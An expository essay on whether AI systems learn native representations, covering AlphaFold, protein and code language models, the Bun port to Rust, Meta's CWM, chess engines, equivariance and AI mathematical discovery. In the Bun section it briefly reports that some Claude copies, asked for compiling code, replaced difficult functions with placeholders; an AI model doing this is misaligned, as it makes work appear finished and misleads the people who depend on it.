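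### Evidence for a learned sense of energy

A protein folds into a low-energy shape, in which its parts attract one another more than they repel. If AlphaFold 2 had learned which shapes have low energy, it would have something like physical intuition and should be able to judge a shape without help from related sequences.

James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov tested this in 2022. They gave AlphaFold 2 a single protein sequence without any related sequences, together with a candidate structure whose amino acids they had hidden. Some candidates were nearly right and others badly wrong. They scored each candidate using both the network's confidence and how closely its output matched the candidate. These scores ranked the candidates by quality better than Rosetta's energy calculation and the leading methods designed for the purpose. Roney and Ovchinnikov concluded that AlphaFold 2 had learned an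 approximate energy function. They proposed that related sequences help the network find roughly the right region among all possible shapes, and that the learned function then guides it to the final structure.

That fits the earlier finding that having more than about 100 related sequences adds little. It contrasts with the coding agents' results, where Rosetta and a conventional force calculation were barely better than chance at picking the better of two attempts. The contrast isn't exact, because both of an agent's attempts may have been far from the right shape, where energies give little guidance.

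A function that ranks predicted shapes of natural proteins well might only be measuring how protein-like each shape looks. Compact shapes with well-formed helices and sheets are usually better predictions, and a network could learn that from many thousands of examples without learning anything about forces. To test whether it has learned physics, researchers have to change the molecule so that the most protein-like shape is no longer the most stable one.

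### Filling a pocket with the wrong residues

In 2025 Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill tested AlphaFold 3 and three similar programs on altered versions of a protein that binds ATP, the molecule cells use to carry energy. They first replaced every amino acid touching the ATP with glycine, the smallest one, which removed most of the contacts that hold the ATP in place. The programs still put it in the same pocket. When the researchers instead used phenylalanine, a bulky amino acid that should fill the pocket, the programs still mostly put the ATP there and sometimes placed atoms on top of one another.

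A person who sees that a binding site is blocked doesn't expect a molecule to fit there. The programs behaved more as if they had recognised a family of proteins that binds ATP and ignored the details. Altered proteins like these don't occur in nature, so the test could be compared to showing a chess master a scrambled board. The master would play worse too, but would still notice that a square was occupied.

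A 2026 study by George Makhatadze at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute found a similar weakness in predictions of a protein's own shape. Technology Networks' *Blind Spots Revealed in AI Tools for Protein Structure Prediction* reports that AlphaFold 2 and a similar program, RoseTTAFold2, produced physically implausible structures for altered sequences. Two programs based on language models, ESMFold and one other, produced fewer. None of the programs did well with amino acids that can gain or lose an electric charge, and all of them overestimated their accuracy.

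### Proteins with more than one shape

Some proteins have two stable shapes. Part of the bacterial protein RfaH, for example, can change from a pair of coils into a barrel of flat strands. A model that estimates energy accurately should rate both shapes highly.

In 2024, Devlina Chakravarty, Lauren Porter and colleagues tested versions of AlphaFold 2 and 3 on proteins that switch between two shapes, making more than 280,000 predictions. The programs found both shapes for 35% of the proteins that were probably in their training data. They succeeded for one of seven proteins outside it, despite a similar number of further predictions. Ranking predictions by AlphaFold 2's confidence also tended to rule out the correct alternative shapes, which is direct evidence against treating confidence as a measure of energy.

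Part of the reason may be that Jumper and colleagues trained AlphaFold 2 to give the one structure most likely to appear in the public database, so a second shape counted as an error. SimpleFold generates many possible structures for each protein, but it also had more trouble with proteins that switch folds than with proteins that shift slightly when they bind something. Its largest model scored 0.73 at covering both shapes of the fold-switching proteins and 0.89 for the others.

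Roney and Ovchinnikov's result is compatible with these failures. The network may have learned a good approximation to energy near the single best-known shape of each natural protein, but little about what happens elsewhere. Its judgement would still be quick and accurate on the cases it trained on, as human vision is with ordinary scenes, but it would lack the understanding that lets a chemist predict what will happen when someone blocks the pocket.

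### Reading a network's intermediate steps

To see how AlphaFold 2 arrives at a structure, Jumper and colleagues froze its parameters and trained a separate structure module to predict a shape from each of its 48 blocks. With four passes through the network, this gave 192 intermediate structures for each protein. For one bacterial protein, the final shape appeared within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a small protein of the virus that causes Covid-19, the network rearranged the pieces through almost its whole depth. The network therefore finds the shape of easy proteins almost immediately, while its processing of hard ones looks more like a search, though both take the same number of steps.

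The read-out shows that the table contains a usable shape early on. It doesn't show why the network prefers one shape to another.

Language models of proteins are in some ways easier to study because they train on sequences alone, filling in hidden amino acids. Biohub hypothesises that this training makes them internalise the rules of folding, and Axios' *Zuckerberg's Biohub unveils AI "world model" of proteins* (2026) quotes Biohub calling its release "a world model of protein biology". Elana Simon and James Zou looked for such knowledge in ESM2, a protein language model, using a method that splits a network's activity into many features. They found up to 2,548 interpretable features in a layer, which matched as many as 143 known biological concepts, such as binding sites. Single units of the network matched far fewer concepts.

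Zhidian Zhang, Ovchinnikov and colleagues reached a more modest conclusion in 2024. They measured how changing one amino acid affected ESM2's predictions at every other position, and used the effects to infer the model's predicted contacts between residues. ESM2 needed only short stretches of sequence around two residues to recover a contact between them, which suggests that it had stored many pairs of fragments that commonly occur together. This resembles a chess master's chunks more than knowledge of physics. Matching a feature to a known concept, such as a binding site, also can't settle whether a model has learned physics, because a model that had only memorised protein families would have such features too.

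### Separating structure, data and evolution

No person could match AlphaFold 2's speed or accuracy, and extra time wouldn't have helped a Foldit player much with a sequence of several hundred residues. But this doesn't clearly show that the form of the representation made the difference, because the design, the training data and the related sequences all improved together.

The best evidence for the design comes from OpenFold, an open rebuild of AlphaFold 2. In 2024 Gustaf Ahdritz, Mohammed AlQuraishi and colleagues trained it on only 1,000 protein chains, less than 1% of the usual set. It was about as accurate as the first AlphaFold, a differently designed system that won CASP in 2018 after training on far more. The later design evidently learns much more from each structure. But each chain still came with related sequences, drawn from databases of millions or billions, so the network had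 information from many more than 1,000 proteins.

Training data can also make a large difference when a model's design stays the same. IRIB News' *هوش مصنوعی با دادههای محرمانه، سرعت کشف دارو را افزایش میدهد* reports that a group of drug companies trained a version of OpenFold3, a rebuild of AlphaFold 3, on more than 20,000 of their private structures, and that it did much better than models trained on public data. The public database contains few examples of proteins bound to drug-like molecules, which may explain some of the failures with altered pockets.

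A cleaner experiment would train a network like AlphaFold 2 and one like SimpleFold on the same measured structures and aligned sequences, without predictions from other systems. It would then repeat the comparison with training sets of different sizes. If the gap in accuracy closed as the sets grew, AlphaFold 2's triangle operations would be a shortcut that enough data could replace. Laboratories may not have measured enough protein structures to settle the question.

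## Language models that program without a built-in sense for code

AlphaFold 2's designers built a table of residue pairs and a rule about triangles into their system. Language models have no comparable built-in structure for code, yet by 2026 they could translate a program of half a million lines into another language. Either they have learned something like the code sense that Yudkowsky proposed in 2000, or programming well does not require one.

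### Code as a row of tokens

A language model receives a program as a sequence of numbered pieces of text called tokens. No part of the model is designed to work out which expressions belong together, and no part runs the program. The model trains mainly by predicting the next token in huge amounts of text. Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team notes in *CWM* (2025) that developers usually treat code like any other text at this stage. Meta's *Code Llama* (2023) models, for example, are standard transformers that predict one token at a time.

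Tokens don't always match the parts of a program that matter. *Debugging code world models* (Rahmani, 2026) gives the example of splitting the text "a-.-.b" wherever "-." occurs. On its own, "-." is a single token, but the longer text is divided into the tokens "a", "-", ".-", "." and "b", so the token for "-." never appears. In Simon's terms, the characters and the tokens are informationally equivalent, but "-." is easier to find in the characters.

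Between about 2018 and 2021, several research groups built some of the structure of code into their models. Uri Alon and colleagues' code2vec represented a function by paths through its syntax tree, a diagram of how its expressions nest, and predicted a name for the function. Miltiadis Allamanis and colleagues linked the places where a program uses the same variable, to find where a programmer had typed the wrong variable. GraphCodeBERT read tokens along with a graph of where each variable's value came from. For the rainfall function, that graph would link `total` to `rain[i]`, `rain[i - days]` and its own previous value.

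Larger models trained on plain text displaced these systems. In 2021 OpenAI's Codex solved 28.8% of a set of short programming problems on the first attempt, while GPT-3, which had no special training on code, solved none. A model that reads plain text can continue a half-written line, which often has no valid syntax tree, and can learn from comments and manuals. But the text models were much bigger and had far more data, so their success doesn't show that the trees were useless.

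### Half a million lines in eleven days

Early coding assistants mostly suggested a few lines at a time. GitHub reported in 2023 that 30% of the suggestions its assistant Copilot made to a million developers ended up in their code. The company's own figure doesn't measure how much of all their code Copilot wrote.

In 2026 a model wrote nearly all the code in a much larger project. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from the language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many kinds of memory error. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig. Up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude worked at once, and after 11 days the new version passed the whole test suite, which contains more than a million checks. The work would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed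 about a year.

These figures are self-reported, and Sumner works for Anthropic. Willison (2026), an independent developer, examined his own copy of Anthropic's tool Claude Code and found the version number of a Bun release that was not yet officially out. This supports Sumner's statement that the tool already runs on the new version, but it isn't evidence of the code's quality.

Reviewing such code also takes a lot of work. The project's change added 1,009,272 lines, which would take one person about a working year to read at 500 lines an hour. Sumner read much of the code alongside the original, but relied mostly on tests and on two other copies of Claude that reviewed each piece. These reviewers received only the change, without the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to look for faults.

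To keep the copies from slowing one another down, Sumner didn't let them run the compiler while they wrote the first draft, and none of that draft worked. The compiler later listed about 16,000 errors, although some came from reorganising the program into about a hundred parts. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, some copies replaced difficult functions with placeholders.

The models produced about 680 tokens in total for each line of the final change. Even if a line of Rust takes 20 tokens, that is more than thirty times the text they kept. Some of the extra text was review and reasoning, which careful engineers do too, but a model that could see its mistakes directly should have needed fewer rounds of correction.

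Sumner counted 19 new bugs that got through, and has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For instance, Zig's `assert` always runs the code inside its brackets, while Rust leaves `debug_assert!` and everything inside it out of the released program. One such instruction, which registered a file so that a web page could update while a developer edited it, worked in testing but was missing from the release. Yudkowsky wanted a code sense to recognise the same algorithm in programs that look different, but here it would have had to notice that two similar-looking lines behave differently.

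### A model trained on execution traces

Meta's Code World Model (CWM) is the closest thing yet to a built-in sense for code. Meta ran Python programs and recorded the contents of the local variables after every line. It collected these traces for more than 120 million functions and trained a 32-billion-parameter model to predict each next line and its effect. CWM is still an ordinary transformer that reads tokens, so the new element is its training data, not a separate module for code.

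For the rainfall function, with the figures 0, 2, 1, 0, 4 and 5 and a run of two days, the trace begins with `total`, `best` and `start` at 2, 2 and 0. The loop then gives these values:

| `i` | `total` | `best` | `start` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The function then returns 3 and 4. The last day is in position 5, which `i` never reaches. A model that predicts this trace has the information it needs to find the mistake, but like a programmer with a debugger, it still has to notice the missing step.

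The FAIR CodeGen Team tested how the traces affect smaller models, with 8 billion parameters, by changing only part of the training data. CruxEval tests whether a model can predict a short function's output without running it. SWE-bench Verified measures how many of 500 real problems in existing software a model can fix.

| Extra training data | Outputs predicted correctly | Software problems fixed |
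|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 14.6% |
| Code changes from GitHub | 44.6% | 18.6% |
| Code changes and execution traces | 73.9% | 18.4% |
| Code changes, traces and records of an AI agent at work | 74.5% | 22.1% |

The traces made the model much better at predicting what code does but no better at repairing software. The repair scores, 18.6% and 18.4%, differ by one problem out of 500. Chance could easily hide a gain of two or three points, and these small models skipped the last stage of CWM's training. But Yudkowsky expected a code sense to make an AI a much better programmer, and a large improvement in predicting outputs didn't do that here.

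The full-sized model's results on CruxEval suggest that it works answers out instead of seeing them.

| How CWM answers | Correct |
|---|---|
| At once, in the trace format | 58.1% |
| At once, as an ordinary question | 66.6% |
| After writing out the full trace | 87.7% |
| After reasoning in ordinary language | 94.3% |

CWM's immediate answers were much worse than the ones it worked out step by step. If the traces had given it a native representation of what code does, we'd expect the immediate answers to be nearly as good, although a person who had to answer right away would also do badly. Reasoning in ordinary language did better than tracing, but it used an average of 1,164 tokens rather than tracing's 497.

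CWM also had to predict whether small programs would ever stop. To get credit for saying that a program runs forever, a model had to supply an input that made it do so. CWM was right 94% of the time when it could reason first, and so was Qwen3-32B, a general model of similar size that lacked CWM's trace training. Without reasoning, CWM scored 37%, worse than always answering that the program stops. The 94% score doesn't conflict with the proof that no procedure can answer this question for every program, because these programs were few and simple.

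### Where the traces break down

A written trace gets longer as the program executes more lines. The six-day example above executes 18 lines, and CWM's traces on CruxEval average about 23 tokens per line, so its trace would take roughly 400 tokens. A trace for a year of rainfall figures would take about 25,000. Rahmani gave CWM 8,000 tokens for each CruxEval function, and some traces reached that limit before finishing.

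CWM had more trouble with text values, or strings, which were 46% of the correct outputs in his test but accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. He then gave CWM chains of simple functions, each applied to the result of the one before. With numbers, lists and other kinds of data, it was right on all 70 chains of five functions. With strings, it was right on 75% of chains of two and 25% of chains of five. It got single string functions right about 95% of the time, so if its errors were independent, it would have got nearly 80% of the chains of five right.

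Rahmani blames tokenization, because changing one character in a string can change how the rest is split into tokens. This is plausible, and training the same model on single characters would test it directly. If he is right, CWM can follow the steps of a program but has a poor representation of one kind of data, strings.

In another test, CWM followed a program that repeatedly shuffled the values of five variables. Its accuracy fell sharply beyond 64 shuffles, and OpenAI's GPT-5 also got worse as the program grew longer. CWM's usual mistake was to write down the wrong next instruction. When Rahmani supplied the correct instructions, CWM still had the right values 90% of the time after 128 shuffles.

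The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) reports that later systems combine execution traces with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) extends the approach by training models to predict a program's state after a debugger command. The aim is a model that can jump to a later line in one step, run a program backwards, or work out which inputs would produce a given state. CWM can't do the first two because it has to step through a program line by line. A model that jumped ahead accurately in long, unfamiliar programs would come much closer to perceiving what those programs do.

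### What researchers find inside the models

A model might have learned a representation of code that doesn't show in its answers, so researchers also study its internal activity. The clearest result concerns the length of a line, which people see without trying. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. Suppose the limit is 50 characters, the line has 42 so far, and the next word is "aluminum". The word and the space before it need nine characters, so the model has to start a new line, but its input contains no character counts.

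Gurnee and colleagues found ten patterns of activity, or features, that each respond to a range of positions in the line. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from 45 to 65. They compare these features to place cells in animals' brains. Together the features trace a curve in a six-dimensional part of the model's activity, and the activity moves along this curve as the position in the line advances. A similar curve represents the line's maximum width. Other parts of the model compare the two curves to estimate how much room remains.

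The features also affect where the model breaks lines. When the researchers replaced the activity for 42 characters with that typical of another count, the model broke the line in a different place. Particular sequences of characters could also disrupt its judgement, much as an optical illusion misleads the eye.

This is good evidence that a general learner can form a native representation that nobody designed. The representation is approximate, since estimates read from the model's activity were typically off by about five characters. The experiments also used prose, and the length of a line usually has no effect on what a program does. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* tested openly available models for the same skill and found that a model's size alone doesn't determine how well it breaks lines.

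### Whether models represent what variables do

Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, studied something closer to the meaning of code, the roles that variables play. They used a list of eleven roles from research on how people understand programs. In the rainfall function, `i` is a "stepper" that moves through predictable values, and `best` is a "most-wanted holder" that keeps the best value so far. They trained probes on five language models. These probes are simple statistical models that predict a variable's role from a language model's internal activity.

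Given one variable with a role and a similar one without it, the probes scored the one with the role higher about 91% of the time. Giving the variables neutral names lowered this by less than two percentage points, so the models weren't relying only on names like `best`.

The team then edited programs so that a variable lost its role, for example by changing how it was updated. The probes scored the original above the edited version in 81% to 88% of pairs, compared with 75% for a simple method that used only the code's text. But in yes-or-no classification, the probes labeled about 70% of the edited variables as still having the role. The models' activity evidently contains some information about what a variable does, mixed with a lot about what such code usually looks like. That would be a serious weakness in a built-in sense for code, because a bug is often a small departure from code that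 looks normal.

The team also tried to make models write variables with a given role by adding to the activity associated with that role. This often changed the role but broke the program. Role changes that left the program working were not clearly more common than with random additions, so the experiment doesn't show that models use information about roles when they write code.

Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether the internal activity of Google's small model Gemma 2, just before it starts writing code, predicts whether the code will be correct. One feature of that activity predicted incorrect programs with an F1 score of 0.821, where 1 is perfect, and they call this reliable. However, their other percentages imply that 272 of the 388 test programs were wrong. Predicting that every program is wrong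 would therefore score 0.824, slightly better than the feature.

Strengthening another feature fixed 11 programs, about 4% of the incorrect ones, and broke 17, about 15% of the correct ones.

### Memory, search and running the program

Language models can also succeed without a sense for code, for example by remembering an enormous number of programs. Tahimic and Cheng cite a 2025 study in which models completed code in places where programmers had once made mistakes. The models were right only 12% of the time and reproduced 44% of the historical bugs word for word.

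Language models can also search for solutions. CWM fixed 53.9% of the SWE-bench problems with one attempt each, and 65.8% when it wrote 16 solutions to each problem and used tests to choose among them. In the Bun project, the compiler and the test suite did much of this checking.

The largest models may have better representations than the small models tested in most of these studies. But the Bun project can't settle this, because its models could remember, search and run programs all at once.

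A better experiment would change the rules of a language without changing how it looks. For example, researchers could tell a model that Python's `range` now includes its second number. The rainfall function would then be correct, and the usual version with `len(rain)` would read past the end of the list and fail. A model that relied on familiar code would still call the rainfall function wrong and the usual version right.

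The researchers would have to forbid the model from running the code or writing out steps, then test it on longer and longer programs. As the programs grew, a model with a native representation should get worse much more slowly than one that simulated each step internally. The researchers could also look for activity in the model that represents the last position the function reads, and alter it, as Gurnee and colleagues did with the length of a line. If the model's answer changed to match, that would be strong evidence that it had learned at least one part of a code sense.

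## Built-in structure compared with general learning

Language models trained on plain text replaced coding models that had syntax trees built in, while AlphaFold 2's built-in triangle operations seem to have let it learn a lot from few protein structures. AI researchers have argued for decades about which outcome to expect. Two short essays from March 2019 state the opposing views.

### The bitter lesson and a reply

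In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton argues that general methods that can use more computation beat built-in human knowledge in the long run. Computers usually don't get much faster during a single research project, so researchers improve their programs by adding their own knowledge of the subject. This helps at first, but computation keeps getting cheaper, and search and learning, the two methods he recommends, can use all that becomes available. In a speech-recognition contest in the 1970s, for example, programs that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract lost to statistical programs that did much more computation.

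Sutton concludes that designers shouldn't build in simple ideas about space, objects or symmetries. Yet he says modern vision networks use "the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances". In ResNet-50, convolution means running the same detectors over every part of a picture. This expresses a symmetry, because moving a cat to the corner of a picture doesn't change what it is.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2019) replied within a week in *A Better Lesson*. He took convolution as evidence that people still design the parts that matter, and thought that making a network learn it would raise the cost of training by many orders of magnitude. He also thought that huge training sets still require human work, because people have to build and label them. He wanted researchers to count the total cost of a solution, including electricity and special chips.

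Counting all the resources a system requires is a good idea. But if preparing training data counts as building in knowledge, no system could be evidence for Sutton's view. Sotala's definition of a module is similarly broad, since it covers nearly any improvement in method.

A fairer test of convolution came in 2020, when Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google trained image classifiers that cut a picture into patches and used no convolution. When trained on a standard collection of 1.3 million pictures, these classifiers did a few percentage points worse than convolutional networks of similar size. With 300 million pictures, they did slightly better. Building in convolution greatly reduced the data needed, but it was unnecessary when there were enough pictures to learn from.

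### Three ways to judge a chess position

A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and replies. Where it stops, it needs an evaluation, a number for how good the position is. Designers have produced that number in different ways.

| Program | Where the evaluation comes from | Positions examined per second |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 1997 | About 8,000 features that people chose | Up to 200 million |
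| AlphaZero, 2017 | A large network that learned by playing against itself | About 60,000 |
| Stockfish since 2020 | A small network with inputs that people designed | Tens of millions on a large computer |

Sutton counts Deep Blue as a victory for search over chess knowledge. Search was its main strength, but its 8,000 hand-chosen features also contained a lot of chess knowledge, so it only partly fits his lesson.

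AlphaZero fits better. DeepMind gave it the rules of chess but no human games. In a 1,000-game match that DeepMind published in 2018, it beat the Stockfish of the time, which still had a hand-designed evaluation, by 155 wins to 6, with the rest drawn. AlphaZero examined a thousandth as many positions per second but did far more computation on each. It ran on four of Google's chips for neural networks, which could do up to six billion small operations per position, while Stockfish had 44 processor cores, or roughly 2,000 clock cycles per position. The result is therefore not a clear victory for representation over capacity.

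DeepMind also had a rough test of built-in symmetry. A Go board has eight equivalent orientations, counting rotations and reflections, and the earlier program AlphaGo Zero used them to get eight times as much training data from each game. AlphaZero did not use them because it also plays chess, which lacks these symmetries (pawns move only forward). It still won 61% of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero. A program that generates its own data by playing itself has less need to multiply that data through symmetry.

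Stockfish's developers adopted a learned evaluation in 2020, using a technique that Yu Nasu had invented for Japanese chess. The network's inputs describe where each piece stands relative to the king. Most moves change only a few inputs, so the program can keep most of its speed by updating its last calculation instead of starting again. Stockfish has won most of the main computer championships since then, often ahead of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. People designed the form of Stockfish's evaluation, and training set the values. Much of the training data now comes from Leela's games, so Stockfish also benefits from a more general learning system.

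### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found that many human chess concepts emerged in AlphaZero's network during training, though nobody had built them in. A general learner can therefore develop some of the same representations as people. The study that taught AlphaZero's concepts to four grandmasters looked instead for concepts people don't already have.

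In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched for patterns in AlphaZero's network activity that were stronger along the line of play it preferred than along the poorer lines it had considered. They kept a pattern only if examples of it could teach an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero to choose the same moves, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed patterns that human games could explain equally well.

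The players were Vladimir Kramnik, Hou Yifan, Maxime Vachier-Lagrave and Dommaraju Gukesh. They answered the puzzles before and after studying AlphaZero's choices, and an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

The journal's table prints the last score as 7 of 15, but the gain listed there fits 7 of 16. Together the players' correct answers rose from 13 to 24 out of 52. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. The paper gives the average gain as 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. The counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the evidence for a gain is weaker than the reported figure suggests.

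One puzzle shows what the players had to learn. A grandmaster put a bishop on a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further along the same diagonal, tempting Black to push a pawn, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. White could later sacrifice the queen and stand better, but the same sacrifice would lose if Black's pawn had not moved forward.

Schut and colleagues found that concept puzzles taught the weaker version of AlphaZero much better than random positions from AlphaZero's games did. They made no such comparison for the grandmasters. They acknowledge that the grandmasters may have learned only to look for stranger moves, though players of this strength do that anyway. The grandmasters also had plenty of time for each puzzle, so their scores can't show whether they came to see the moves at a glance.

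People can evidently learn parts of a machine's representation, at least parts that a weaker program can also learn. But some of it may be little use without the machine's capacity. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues point out in their 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, that AlphaZero can calculate its way through complicated positions that a person would sensibly avoid. A player who learned to value such positions but couldn't calculate as well might lose more games.

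### Equivariance with more data and more computation

Chess programs differ in too many ways to show how much one piece of built-in structure helps. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) tested one such piece, equivariance, in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, using a problem with an exact symmetry. Given two snapshots of three to ten rigid objects falling and colliding, a network had to predict the next one. The Qualcomm researchers compared an ordinary transformer with an equivariant one that some of them helped design.

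One set of experiments fixed the amount of computation and varied the amount of data. The equivariant model did much better with little data, but the ordinary model largely caught up when it was trained on randomly transformed copies of the same scenes, provided it made enough passes through the data.

In the other set, they gave both models practically unlimited data and varied the computation a thousandfold. The equivariant model had about half the squared error of the ordinary model at every level of computation. According to the curve they fitted for the ordinary model, it would need about 13 times as much computation to halve its error, so in this test the symmetry helped about as much as 13 times the hardware would. Because the advantage stayed a roughly constant factor as computation grew, it is closer to giving the archivists faster robots than to reordering their files.

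The practical advantage may be smaller, because Brehmer and colleagues counted theoretical operations, and two models with the same count could differ in training time by up to a factor of ten. The equivariant model was among those that used the hardware less efficiently. The ordinary model also had some built-in structure, since the researchers made both models move each object as a rigid whole. They say that one benchmark can't settle the question, and their largest runs used about a millionth of the computation behind the biggest language models of the time.

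A later study, by Khang Ngo and Siamak Ravanbakhsh in 2025, found a stronger effect. They trained networks to predict the forces between atoms, and the errors of equivariant models fell faster than those of other models as computation grew, so their lead widened. If that holds for larger models, built-in symmetry can also change how the computation a problem requires grows.

Images are different, because their symmetries are usually only approximate. According to *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022), an image network's size, data and training method can affect its equivariance more than its architecture does. All the kinds of network tested were less equivariant on unfamiliar images than on their training images.

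### Olympiad problems in formal and ordinary language

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, gives a less controlled comparison. In 2024 Google DeepMind tested two specialised systems on that year's problems. AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program checks every step. AlphaGeometry 2 combined a language model with a program that derives consequences from a list of geometrical facts. Some proofs need an addition to the original figure. For example, to prove that a triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees, people draw a line through one corner, parallel to the opposite side. Rules can't easily supply such additions, so the language model proposed extra points.

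AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. But people had first translated the problems into formal language. AlphaProof also took up to three days on one problem, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours each.

At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, general models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the time limit. The olympiad's coordinators marked Google's answers, and three former medallists marked OpenAI's. Lean had checked proofs line by line the year before, but no program did so for these.

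The change from 2024 to 2025 looks like an example of Sutton's lesson, though neither company said how much computation it used, and the systems from the two years differed substantially. Google had also trained its model on mathematical proofs, given it a collection of good solutions and added hints about olympiad problems to its instructions, which is what Brooks meant by moving the human work elsewhere.

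### How many balls can touch one ball

Six coins fit around a seventh of the same size. In three dimensions, 12 equal balls can touch one in the middle, and in four dimensions 24 can. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* that mathematicians know the exact maximum only in dimensions 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 24. In 11 dimensions, they know it is at most 868. Finding an arrangement proves that at least that many balls fit, and the best known arrangement had 592.

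In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 non-overlapping balls in 11 dimensions that all touch a central ball of the same size. AlphaEvolve uses language models to rewrite a computer program, scores each new version automatically, and keeps the better ones as starting points for the next round. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a setup in which researchers told AlphaEvolve how many directions to produce and placed a ball in each.

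According to *GigaEvo* (2025), which describes a similar open-source system, AlphaEvolve worked with points whose coordinates are whole numbers. It's enough to find 593 points where the distance between any two is at least the distance from the centre to the farthest point. In the triangle formed by the centre and any two of the points, the side between the points is then the longest, or equal longest, so the angle at the centre is at least 60 degrees. That is the smallest angle at which two balls can touch the central ball without overlapping. Any computer can quickly check all 175,528 pairs, and using whole numbers avoids rounding errors.

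AlphaEvolve's arrangement of 593 balls in eleven-dimensional space isn't much evidence of geometric intuition. People chose the form of the problem, a language model wrote programs, and the programs searched. Someone who could see eleven-dimensional space as well as we see a table of coins should also have some idea of whether a 594th ball would fit, but the arrangement doesn't show whether one would. Such insight would help most in proving that no more balls fit, and AlphaEvolve's users had no good way to make it prove that.

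The record lasted about a year. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes EinsteinArena, a website where AI agents submit solutions to open problems and read one another's work. One agent improved another's arrangement of 594 balls until the overlaps were tiny. It then noticed that the numbers describing the angles between balls were nearly all close to simple values such as −2, 0 and 1, and making them exact produced a valid arrangement. An agent later found that the arrangements of 594 to 600 balls shared the same 496 directions, and a search for other arrangements with this kind of structure reached 604 balls.

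These agents did change the representation, from long decimals to exact values with a visible pattern. This resembles Bob noticing that the winning combinations form a square, except that the agents found the pattern by examining the output of a long numerical search. The site doesn't record who runs each agent, so it's unclear how much people helped.

Yang and colleagues claim that their system, Qiushi Engine, set new records in 19 dimensions. In 25 dimensions, searches that add one ball at a time had never got past 197,579 balls. The system moved a whole layer of 552 balls together, keeping the distances within the layer the same, which made room for one more. The researchers conclude that an arrangement that looks full in one representation can have room in another. Their preprint includes certificates that others can check by exact calculation, but readers have only the team's word for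 how independently the system worked.

Two other results from 2026 relied more openly on people. *Structure of kissing arrangements in R^12* (2026) describes a numerical search that started from known structure and reached 841 balls in twelve dimensions, one more than the usual 840. The same method produced 842 directions, but some pairs were only about 59.94 degrees apart, short of the required 60. For *Improved lower bounds for the kissing number in dimensions 49 to 61* (2026), an AI agent wrote and ran the code and drafted the paper, while the author chose the problem, the approach and the experiments, and checked the verification code and the certificates.

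### When built-in structure helps and when it hinders

Built-in structure is useful when it is exactly true and examples are scarce or expensive. Measured protein structures are scarce, whereas AlphaZero could generate its own examples by playing as many games as its hardware allowed. Even with plenty of data, an exact symmetry can save computation, as in the test with colliding objects.

That test also shows how a designer can build in the wrong symmetry. Objects fall downwards, so turning a scene on its side changes what happens next. Brehmer and colleagues could treat every orientation alike only because they gave the network the direction of gravity and rotated that direction along with the scene. Without that input, the equivariant model could not have learned which way things fall from any amount of data, though an ordinary model could have.

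Hand-made structure can also be too narrow. The formal language of the first AlphaGeometry could express about two-thirds of the olympiad's geometry problems since 2000, and its designers had to extend it before AlphaGeometry 2 could attempt nearly nine in ten. Similarly, a chess program that gives every queen a fixed value will tend to reject a sacrifice whose benefits come slowly. The aim is to rule out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones, as one reader of Brooks's essay put it.

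### Who makes the representation and whether it wins

Whether people designed a representation or a system learned it is a separate question from whether the representation makes the system superior. Deep Blue's evaluation came mostly from people, AlphaZero's from training, and Stockfish's from both, and all three beat the best human players of their time or would have. Finding out how much the representation contributes requires testing it without search.

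In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 3,055 when it chose moves from its neural network alone, without looking ahead. The program that beat the European champion in 2015 did look ahead, and its rating was close to that, at 3,144. With search, AlphaGo Zero's rating was 5,185. The network had something like a native representation of Go, good enough to play at a professional level without search. But it needed search to get far beyond people, and programs that searched without such a network had never beaten a professional on a full-sized board without a handicap.

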